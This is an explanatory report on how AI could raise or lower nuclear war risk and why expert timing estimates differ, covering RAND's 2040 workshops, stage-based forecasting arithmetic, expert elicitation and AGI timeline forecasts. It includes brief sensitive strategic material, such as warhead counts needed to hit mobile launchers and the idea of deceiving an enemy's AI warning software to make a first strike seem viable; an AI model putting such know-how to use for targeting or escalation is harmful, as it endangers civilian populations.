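# AI-enabled nuclear risk over the next five to thirty years: how experts estimate the timing, and why the estimates differ

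## How could AI raise the risk of nuclear war?

AI-enabled nuclear risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence makes nuclear war, or the spread of nuclear weapons to new owners, more likely. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). Experts who estimate the timing of this risk give horizons from a few years to several decades, partly because they disagree about technology, but also in good part because they are estimating the timing of different things.

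### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means threatening retaliation so that an adversary decides not to attack. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out. A state that keeps every missile at a known location, within reach of accurate enemy warheads, may have a large arsenal and no way to retaliate. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. This capability guards against a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable so much of an enemy's nuclear force that it cannot retaliate effectively. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each reached the point where an all-out attack would have led to the attacker's own ruin, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk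 of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND Corporation paper that grew out of three expert workshops, stresses that this was a condition and not a strategy; both superpowers hoped to escape it.

States protect the second strike by spreading weapons over carriers with different weaknesses. Missiles in concrete silos are quick to fire and hard to destroy, but they cannot move. Ballistic missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and rely on staying hidden. Truck-mounted launchers can drive away. Bombers are slow, but they can take off on warning and turn back. According to Geist and Lohn, missiles long ago became accurate enough to threaten silos, which pushed the big powers towards submarines and mobile launchers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the United States has kept a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers since the early 1960s. According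 to its *Defense Primer* on strategic forces, the triad began with each armed service wanting part of the arsenal, and the Pentagon only later argued that the carriers' strengths complemented one another. That argument is still sound, because an attacker has to defeat every kind of carrier at once.

A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack can plan to launch as soon as its sensors report one, give commanders in the field the authority to launch, or strike first. Each of these options makes it easier to start a war by accident. Geist and Lohn describe a tension between first-strike stability, where nobody can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation, and crisis stability, where leaders can get through a confrontation without sliding into war. The threat of large, automatic retaliation strongly deters a surprise attack, but it is very dangerous during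 a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, when both sides are moving forces to send signals.

### Four routes to higher risk

AI could help an attacker find nuclear forces, destroy them, or intercept the missiles that survive. To hit a missile truck, for example, an attacker has to spot it, tell it from a decoy and get a weapon there before it drives away. In the late 1980s a US research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use the AI of its day to turn reconnaissance data into target plans for bombers hunting Soviet mobile missiles. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes a present-day version, in which drones watch a wide area and algorithms merge their feeds in close to real time. The main reason for doubt, he writes, is that the truck keeps moving while the target data and then the weapon are on their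 way. Precise conventional weapons make this use of AI more worrying, because leaders can threaten to use them against nuclear forces far more believably than they can threaten a nuclear strike. Missile defence adds to the worry, because a system that could never stop a full salvo might stop the missiles left after a first strike.

Nuclear command systems are also a target, because surviving weapons are useless if the order to fire never reaches them. These systems, known as NC3, are the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. SIPRI gives the example of a state using AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both the conventional and the nuclear forces of its opponent. The attacker may want only to blind the conventional forces, but the opponent cannot know that and may respond as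 if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

AI could also cause misjudgement or fear in a crisis without damaging any weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false because he knew the system was new and thought a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. The system had misread sunlight passing through clouds (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). It did not use machine learning, but Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position may have worked for years with a system that is nearly always right and no longer think to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A military that trusted its algorithms completely might also remove the watch officers, leaving nobody to question a false alarm. If AI speeds up conventional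 war, leaders may also fear losing before they have had time to think, and may adopt the hair-trigger arrangements described above.

The last route is that AI could help a state or group without nuclear weapons to acquire one. Uplift is how much AI raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools they have. For example, if a government's enrichment programme has stalled because it employs too few good engineers, an AI system that could diagnose the programme's faults might save it years, though the government would still need the uranium and the plant. Surveys of the field often leave this route out. The Center for a New American Security's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) sorts the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons into command systems, the structure of the nuclear balance, and the entanglement of conventional systems with nuclear risks, none of which covers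 a newcomer building a bomb. This route also leads less directly to war. A new owner of nuclear weapons would add new pairs of nuclear rivals. Geist and Lohn point out that several overlapping rivalries among nine nuclear states have already replaced the roughly two-sided contest of the Cold War.

### How AI could lower the risk

Much of the same technology could also make war less likely, and the strongest case is early warning. Software that recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to decide, and better filtering of false alarms would also help. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those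 of known missiles, or flag sensors whose readings look faulty. Flagging faulty sensors matters because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Beyond early warning, Messmer sees promise in treaty verification, and Geist and Lohn suggest that an AI adviser of proven quality could reduce human error.

There is no large record of nuclear attacks from which an algorithm could learn, so developers would have to train it on simulations. Real nuclear crises are also few and unlike one another. This lack of data matters more for some tasks than for others. SIPRI distinguishes predictions based on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions about what an opponent intends. AI may do well only at the first kind. If so, it has a fair chance of helping an operator recognize that a detected object is not a missile, but a poor chance of helping a president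 judge whether a real launch is a test, a signal or the start of a war.

Horowitz sets out the arguments on whether the benefits of AI in nuclear systems outweigh the dangers, and concludes that militaries are at too early a stage with the technology for evidence to settle the question. A forecast that counts only the ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war therefore does not estimate AI's net effect on that risk.

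### Four dates

If an air force is building software to track missile trucks, the question "when will AI threaten mobile missiles?" can refer to any of four dates. The first is when the software succeeds in a trial. Another, perhaps later, is when crews come to depend on it in operations, which is the arrival date in the strict sense. The other two are when the rival government comes to believe that the software works and when the chance of war changes. These dates can be far apart.

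The most familiar gap is between a technology's first demonstration and its practical use. Horowitz cites Robert Fulton, who offered the submarine to the British Admiralty roughly a century before German submarines in the First World War did what he had envisioned. Software develops faster, but a tracking system also needs aircraft, sensors and radio links, and military hardware is slow to build, for defenders as much as for attackers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first US Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020 and due for completion in 2031, and adds that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

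Accounts differ on how much militaries already use AI in nuclear operations. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), calls AI "a present reality" in this field and describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring it into both conventional forces and nuclear command. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), say that AI in nuclear operations is for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis and office tasks. Much of the difference depends on what counts as a nuclear system. A broad definition would include an intelligence tool that shapes a president's understanding of a crisis, while a narrower one would exclude it because it is far removed from the weapons themselves.

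Beliefs about what an AI system can do can raise the risk of nuclear war before the system works. Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking an enemy's launchers needs only to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does. They cite missile defence as a precedent, because pursuing it can unsettle an arms race even when the technology is not viable. In November 2015, Russian television showed a briefing slide about a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now named Poseidon, in what most Western observers judged to be a deliberate leak. Analysts were soon debating what the weapon meant for deterrence, yet more than ten years later Horowitz still reports controversy over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Beliefs can also lag behind the technology. Horowitz expects new technologies to pass through an early period of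 overconfidence and then, often after accidents, a "trust gap" in which they work better than their users think. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, kept using muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were ready.

Officials care about the date on which the chance of war changes, but nobody can observe it. That date may come before any capability works. Geist and Lohn think that Russian leaders, worried about what the United States might one day do to their mobile missiles, moved towards launching during an attack rather than after it. If so, fear of a future capability raised the risk of accidental war. The date may also never come, because the defender finds a countermeasure (decoys, jamming, quieter submarines) or the would-be attacker does not trust its own system enough to attack.

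### What a forecast states

Forecasters usually summarise their view of when an event will happen in a few numbers. The median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. An interval gives two years and the probability that the event falls between them; an 80 per cent interval normally leaves a 10 per cent chance on either side. Reports often omit the probability that the event never happens, which changes what the other numbers mean. For example, a forecaster might give a capability a 20 per cent chance of never arriving and a median arrival date of 2045 if it does arrive. Her probability of arrival by 2045 is then half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, so her overall median is later than 2045. Her overall 80 per cent interval has no final year, because she gives "never" a probability of more than 10 per cent.

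A range may also describe the spread of answers across a group rather than one person's uncertainty. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected an algorithm to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, with answers running from about 15 years to almost 85. The survey long predates current systems, so only the width of the range is of interest here. It shows how far apart the experts were but not how unsure each one was, since a panel of confident people who disagree can produce the same spread as a panel of people who share the same doubt.

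A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some other stated event happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the chance of nuclear war over a decade at 4 per cent if submarines become easy to track and 2 per cent if they do not, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they will. Her overall estimate is 0.1 × 4 plus 0.9 × 2, or 2.2 per cent. She could correctly say that trackable submarines would double the risk, or that the prospect of them adds 0.2 percentage points, but a defence ministry would set very different budgets depending on which statement it used.

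A single range for "AI-enabled nuclear risk" is hard to use because it can mix answers to different questions. Combining the four routes with the four dates gives sixteen questions, even before specifying a country, a condition or the probability that the event never happens. Two experts could therefore give different answers without disagreeing. One who answers "five years" may be thinking of the first time a duty officer defers to a mistaken machine, while another who answers "thirty" may be thinking of when a navy can track every hostile submarine on patrol.

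## Where does a range such as five to thirty years come from?

The phrase "five to thirty years" describes the spread of dates published in studies of AI and nuclear war, and does not appear to come from any single study. Many of these dates are question horizons, which are end dates that researchers chose before asking anyone for a judgement. Others are estimates of when something will happen. A question horizon mostly reflects the study's design, whereas an estimate rests on assumptions that readers can examine to see which ones make the date early or late.

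### Where 2040 came from

Geist and Lohn's conclusions concern the year 2040 because their paper belonged to Security 2040, a project that RAND's president had launched to study security risks in the coming decades. RAND lists the project's first three subjects as AI and nuclear stability, 3D printing, and the concept of speed. Since all three shared the same date, it cannot have come from an analysis of nuclear forces. The World Economic Forum (2018) described the project's purpose as looking over the horizon to anticipate threats, which is different from estimating when a threat will arrive.

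The paper drew on three workshops in 2017, including one in Santa Monica on 1 May attended by sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers. The organisers assumed that world politics would be easier to predict than AI, so they started from four political scenarios and asked where AI might fit in. In one, the US-Russian New START arms treaty collapses and Russia gains a significant lead in strategic weapons by the early 2030s. In the other three, China reaches parity with the United States and Russia, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to persuade an invading Indian force to withdraw, and a collapsing North Korean regime attacks its neighbours. Because military procurement is slow, the participants assumed that armed forces would have weapons much like those already in development, but that AI could advance much faster. They seemed to agree that adding advanced AI to those weapons would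 be destabilising, but also that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter.

The 19 people who met in San Francisco on 25 May were a more mixed group. Seven described their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. They split into subgroups to discuss whether AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. One subgroup, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another disagreed, arguing that an adversary can fool most machine-learning systems, so a state could hide its launchers by deceiving the software used to find them. That subgroup included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that deceive another.

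The last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June, had 15 participants, including officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. The organisers asked the participants how they would thwart an enemy using AI to make strategic forces vulnerable. The participants suggested attacking the sensors and the communications network rather than the AI. They reached no consensus about deceiving the software. Geist and Lohn thought this was possibly because most participants did not know the technical details.

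Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps:

- **Complacents**, who tended to focus more on technology than on strategy, thought the problems too hard for AI. They doubted, for example, that software could gather enough data or tell real launchers from decoys, even by 2040.
- **Alarmists** thought that AI would upset the nuclear balance, or would at least frighten a government into striking first or building more weapons. Some of the workshop participants had worked on earlier algorithms for similar purposes, and the ineptitude of the results had made them uneasy.
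- **Subversionists** concentrated on an adversary's ability to trick an AI system, which could lead to either conclusion. A government that was sure it could deceive the enemy's tracking software might feel safe again, but one that was sure it could deceive the enemy's warning software might think a first strike would succeed.

Geist and Lohn suspected that the AI engineers who came to the workshops were more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so Complacents may have been underrepresented.

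The statement about 2040 is also conditional, because Geist and Lohn concentrated on futures in which AI makes substantial progress but remains fallible. They reasoned that a stall in AI would leave the nuclear balance much as it was, and that superintelligence would either save humanity or destroy it, with or without nuclear weapons. They thought the cases in between had more support among experts but gave no probability for them.

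Their arguments also imply different dates for different dangers. They wrote that even a modest improvement in combining data about an enemy's missiles might substantially undermine a state's sense of security and make a crisis more dangerous. An improvement of that size, and the fear it causes, could come well before 2040. Destroying mobile missiles is much harder. In a RAND model, a launcher could drive away during a warhead's ten-minute flight, so even an attacker who knew its exact location when firing needed three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover the area it could have reached. One or two nuclear-armed cruise missiles would be enough, but only if the attacker fired them from close by. Geist and Lohn thought that AI might overcome some of these limits fairly soon but was less likely to overcome others by 2040, so the ability to destroy mobile missiles could come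 well after that.

According to the paper, the participants agreed that AI had "significant potential to upset the foundations of nuclear stability" by 2040. The paper does not give any participant's own estimate of a year. The trade publication Army Technology then reported that AI could disrupt the basis of nuclear deterrence by 2040, which is a fair summary but makes the date look like a finding. Anyone who agrees that something could happen by 2040 must also agree that it could happen by 2050, so if RAND had called its project Security 2050, the same people could have endorsed the same sentence with the later date.

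Other researchers also chose their horizons, 2045 and the 2050s, in advance. A fixed date gets closer every year. The year 2040 was 22 years away when the RAND paper came out and is 14 years away in 2026. To a reader who converts such dates into "years from now", the danger would seem to be approaching even if AI had made no progress and nobody had learned anything new.

### Building a date from its stages

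A forecaster can estimate when a technology will arrive by dividing the work into stages and asking how long each will take. For a new kind of sensor that finds missile trucks under camouflage, AI would first have to become good enough to do the underlying research. Engineers would then have to turn that research into a device that works outside the laboratory. Finally, a military would have to build the device in quantity, train crews to use it and connect it to weapons.

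Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI stage takes 2, 6 or 15 years, the device stage takes 1, 3 or 8, and deployment takes 2, 4 or 7. Each value is equally likely, and the stages are independent, so a quick AI stage makes a quick deployment no more or less likely. The shortest of the 27 combinations takes 5 years (2 + 1 + 2) and the longest takes 30 (15 + 8 + 7). The median is 16 years, and 6 of the combinations take ten years or less.

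This forecaster could truthfully report a range of five to thirty years, even though she does not expect any single stage to take longer than 15 years. She also thinks both ends of the range are unlikely, with a chance of less than 4 per cent each, because only one combination of stage lengths gives 5 years and only one gives 30.

The table shows how the answer changes when she learns something new or alters an assumption.

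| Assumption | Range in years | Median | Chance of arrival within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent stages | 5–30 | 16 | 22% |
| AI stage takes 2 years | 5–17 | 10 | 56% |
| Deployment takes 4 years | 7–27 | 14 | 22% |
| All stages short, middling or long together | 5, 13 or 30 | 13 | 33% |
| Independent stages, with a 50% chance that countermeasures defeat the capability | 5–30, or never | 30 | 11% |

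If we learn that the AI stage will take 2 years, the range shrinks by just over half and the chance of arrival within ten years more than doubles. Learning that deployment will take 4 years trims the range only slightly at each end and leaves the ten-year chance unchanged. The AI stage matters more because it has the widest range of possible lengths. It accounts for about 70 per cent of the variance (a standard measure of spread) of the total. With these numbers, most of the money for better forecasts should go to the AI stage. That would change if, for example, deployment could take anywhere from 2 to 25 years.

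Experts may also disagree about whether a stage is necessary. Geist and Lohn thought gradual progress with existing techniques might be enough to make some long-sought military tools practical, such as automatic target-recognition software. For such a tool, the AI stage is already over, and the other two stages in the example take between 3 and 15 years, with a median of 8. An expert who thinks present-day AI is good enough will therefore give a much earlier date than one who is waiting for AI to make a scientific discovery, even if they agree about everything else.

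### Stages that speed up together

Real stages are unlikely to be independent. An AI system that could do the research for a new sensor could probably also help engineers build it, and a government that feared a rival would probably spend more on both building and deployment. In the extreme case, all the stages are short, middling or long together, and the total can only be 5, 13 or 30 years. The chances of arrival in 5 years and in 30 years each rise from 1 in 27 to 1 in 3. The range stays the same and the average is still 16 years, so an official who saw only those figures would miss the change, even though it matters for deciding whether to prepare for a surprise within five years.

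The correlation can also be negative. A short AI stage might go with a slow deployment if AI improved so fast that new designs kept making half-built systems outdated. Pairing AI stages of 2, 6 and 15 years with deployments of 7, 4 and 2 years, respectively, narrows the range to 10 to 25 years.

Modellers often assume that a model's parameters are independent because estimating the correlations takes so much work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts and was co-written by Andrew Lohn of the RAND study, points out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models ignore these correlations. The paper calls this assumption of independence "rarely justified", because an AI system useful for one step of an attack is likely to be useful for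 the others too. Its examples come from cyberattacks, but the same reasoning applies to an AI system that speeds up both research and engineering.

### The chance that it never arrives

The capability eventually arrives in all 27 combinations. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that countermeasures defeat it, whatever the date. This halves the chance of arrival by any given year, from 22 to 11 per cent within ten years and from certainty to 50 per cent within thirty. The median moves from 16 years to 30, although the forecaster's estimates for the length of each stage have not changed. If she thought countermeasures even slightly more likely to work, her chance of arrival would never reach 50 per cent, and her forecast would have no median. Two experts with the same view could therefore give different answers, one saying "about 16 years, if it can be done" and the other "about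 30 years, allowing for failure".

A flat 50 per cent is too simple, because defenders also need time. If no countermeasure could be ready within ten years, the chance of arrival within ten years would stay at 22 per cent, and countermeasures would help only against later arrivals. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* raises a similar worry that, because strategic defence systems change so slowly, a country might be unable to stay ahead of an adversary looking for ways to defeat them if AI sped up science appreciably. A short AI stage would then bring the date forward and make a defence less likely to be ready. Few models can represent this because most, according to Jackson and colleagues, depict a single moment, with a likely attack and a fixed defender. Jackson and colleagues doubt that one representative attack is enough to describe the risk over a single year, let alone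 several.

Some published ratings combine the chance that a development will occur with how soon it might. Aird and Aldred (2023), in *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, scored 17 developments, from neutron bombs to missile defence, on a scale they called "Likelihood / Closeness". Better detection of nuclear launchers scored medium/high, and AI-assisted weapon design medium/low. They acknowledge that the scale merges two different things, and contrast a development that is moderately likely to occur quite soon and moderately likely never to occur with one that is very likely to occur in 15 to 25 years but not before. Both might score "medium", but a government would have to prepare for the first at once and would have more than a decade to prepare for the second. The scores deserve little weight, because Aird and Aldred describe the result as a blog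 post that falls short of the usual standards of Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that supported Aird's work.

### Asking experts for the numbers

There are no past cases to show how long each stage will take for a technology that does not exist yet, so forecasters ask experts. The usual careful method is structured expert elicitation. Each expert makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the estimates, each expert has a chance to revise, and the organisers combine the revised figures. The RAND workshops produced much discussion but no published estimates to combine.

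Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this procedure to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. They divide an attack into steps and ask experts about each one separately. For every quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts also do simple calibration exercises. During the discussion, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range political questions) probe the experts' reasons. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

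The way the organisers combine the answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose three experts supplied the lengths in the invented example, one giving the short value for every stage, one the middle value and one the long value. If the organisers mix one expert's answer for the AI stage with another's for the deployment stage, they get the 27 totals and a 1 in 27 chance of arrival in 5 years. If they keep each expert's answers together, they get totals of 5, 13 and 30 years and a 1 in 3 chance of arrival in 5 years. Murray and colleagues keep the answers together, drawing all the values for each run of their simulation from one expert. This allows for the possibility that an expert who expects one stage to go quickly expects the same of the others.

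Elicitation is harder to apply to nuclear forces, because few people know enough about both AI and nuclear forces. To estimate when AI could make missile trucks easy to find, an expert would need to know how fast AI is improving, how easily an enemy could deceive it, and how missile units move, hide and receive orders. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, say that people with both kinds of knowledge are even rarer than specialists in the risk itself, and that the workshop participants thought such people necessary for meaningful estimates. Murray and colleagues expect a worse shortage in biology than in cybersecurity, because biology has less in common with AI. The shortage is probably at least as severe in nuclear strategy, especially as governments keep much of the relevant information secret. At RAND's San Francisco workshop, only three of the 19 participants said they worked in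 both AI and national security, which is a much broader field than nuclear forces.

Cybersecurity experts seem able to recognise a bad estimate in their own field. Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer 12 probabilities with the reasons for them, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. But they tested only one reviewer, and he could compare the figures with a long record of real attacks. Without such a record, it is hard to imagine anyone spotting a false figure for the deployment of a sensor that nobody has invented. The estimates also covered only the next 12 months, and Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

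The substitutes for scarce experts also have problems. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question whether superforecasters can judge such technical matters. Murray and colleagues used language models to stand in for cybersecurity experts. Two groups of human experts gave different estimates, and the models agreed closely with one of them. Jackson and colleagues also see a risk of circularity in asking AI systems to judge the dangers of systems like themselves.

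Organisers could ask AI specialists only about the AI stage and military specialists only about deployment, so that each group answers questions it understands. But somebody would still have to judge whether a quick AI stage makes a quick deployment more likely. In the invented example, that judgement could raise the estimated chance of arrival in five years ninefold.

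## How soon could AI speed up military research?

Real forecasters have studied the AI stage of the invented forecast more than the other two stages. They estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people, or when AI will be able to take over the work of the companies that build it, but rarely when it will be able to do military research. Their dates for these milestones range from 2027 to the second half of this century.

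### What each forecast is about

The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition of AGI, the system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

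The year 2050 is therefore a conditional forecast. If we treat the median answers as one person's, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and the overall median falls in the late 2050s. The experts were also asked to predict what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what each of them believes. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an earlier, similarly worded question, as noted in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

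The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones. It is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that governments do not intervene to slow it.

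Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On those figures, the gain has to grow from 1 (twice as fast) to 19 (twenty times as fast), which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. Surveys of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead thought the group's model was too confident, and gave an automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035.

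In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them thought it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task would exist before 2028.

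The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend) by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast, and a company can adopt a target that it has only a modest chance of meeting. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he gave earlier in 2026. He would require more than good test scores to call a system AGI. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he proposes giving a system only the knowledge available in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

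None of these milestones is the same as AI being able to do the physics behind a new military sensor. An automated coder could help with only part of that work, and a superhuman AI researcher might be expert at training neural networks but know little about the sea. AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, would have to be able to do a naval physicist's desk work, but a specialised system might do that work years before any system met the rest of the definition.

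### Definitions and disagreement

Estimates differ partly because people use the word AGI carelessly. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to score the prediction a year later. Even with a definition, people can disagree about whether the same systems qualify. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 per cent said that AGI already existed, another 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 4 per cent thought it impossible.

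Definitions cannot explain most of the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and AI Futures, however. AI Futures forecast AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, which is at least as hard to build as the panel's milestone, AI that beats the 90th percentile at most of them. Yet the AI Futures forecasters gave their milestone at least a 35 per cent chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of its own by 2039. The panel's system must also be cheap enough and on sale, and a majority must agree that it exists, which could account for a few years of delay. AI Futures also assumes that nobody slows development, and it had six more months of evidence. Even so, a difference of decades is hard to explain without a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

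The panel's experts also disagree a good deal with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their answers, across all the panel's questions, to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Since the experts all answered the same questions, most of this spread would probably remain even if all forecasters used the same definitions.

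The effect of a definition also depends on how quickly the forecaster expects AI to progress from one milestone to the next. The AI Futures group expects automated AI researchers to improve AI so quickly that they would soon surpass people at everything else, so choosing a different milestone changes its forecast by perhaps a year or two. Someone who expects automation to spread slowly from coding to other work could forecast an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050.

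### How recent forecasts have fared

The best evidence of the panel's accuracy comes from a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what both groups had expected by the end of the year.

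Mathematics may provide a more striking case. Murphy and colleagues reported a median forecast of a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of successful independent checks by 27 November, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not yet recognised the proof. If the proof stands, it came 14 years before the forecast's deadline. That would be consistent with the forecast,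 which covered any date up to 2040, but the median forecast also implied a 40 per cent chance that AI would not achieve this by then.

Forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. In August the AI Futures group judged that progress was running at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November it thought that one important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research, was five months ahead of the scenario. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive in the group, that speed-up had less than a 4 per cent chance of coming so soon.

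A forecaster who moves a date by a year or more after a single report was less certain than the original date suggested. When frontier AI has surprised forecasters recently, it has mostly been by advancing faster than they expected, which is some reason to move slow forecasts earlier. But the clearest surprises were in software and mathematics, where success is easy to score, so they do not show that a forecast for all non-physical work is too slow by the same amount.

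### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI Futures changed its dates because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant.

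Until then, one could reasonably say that AI had not doubled the speed of research. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR's estimate also falls slightly short of an AI-driven doubling. If AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, and the estimate covers roughly one year at one company. But the shortfall is now too small to support much of an argument. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling plausibly due to AI.

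METR warned that its benchmark index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it.

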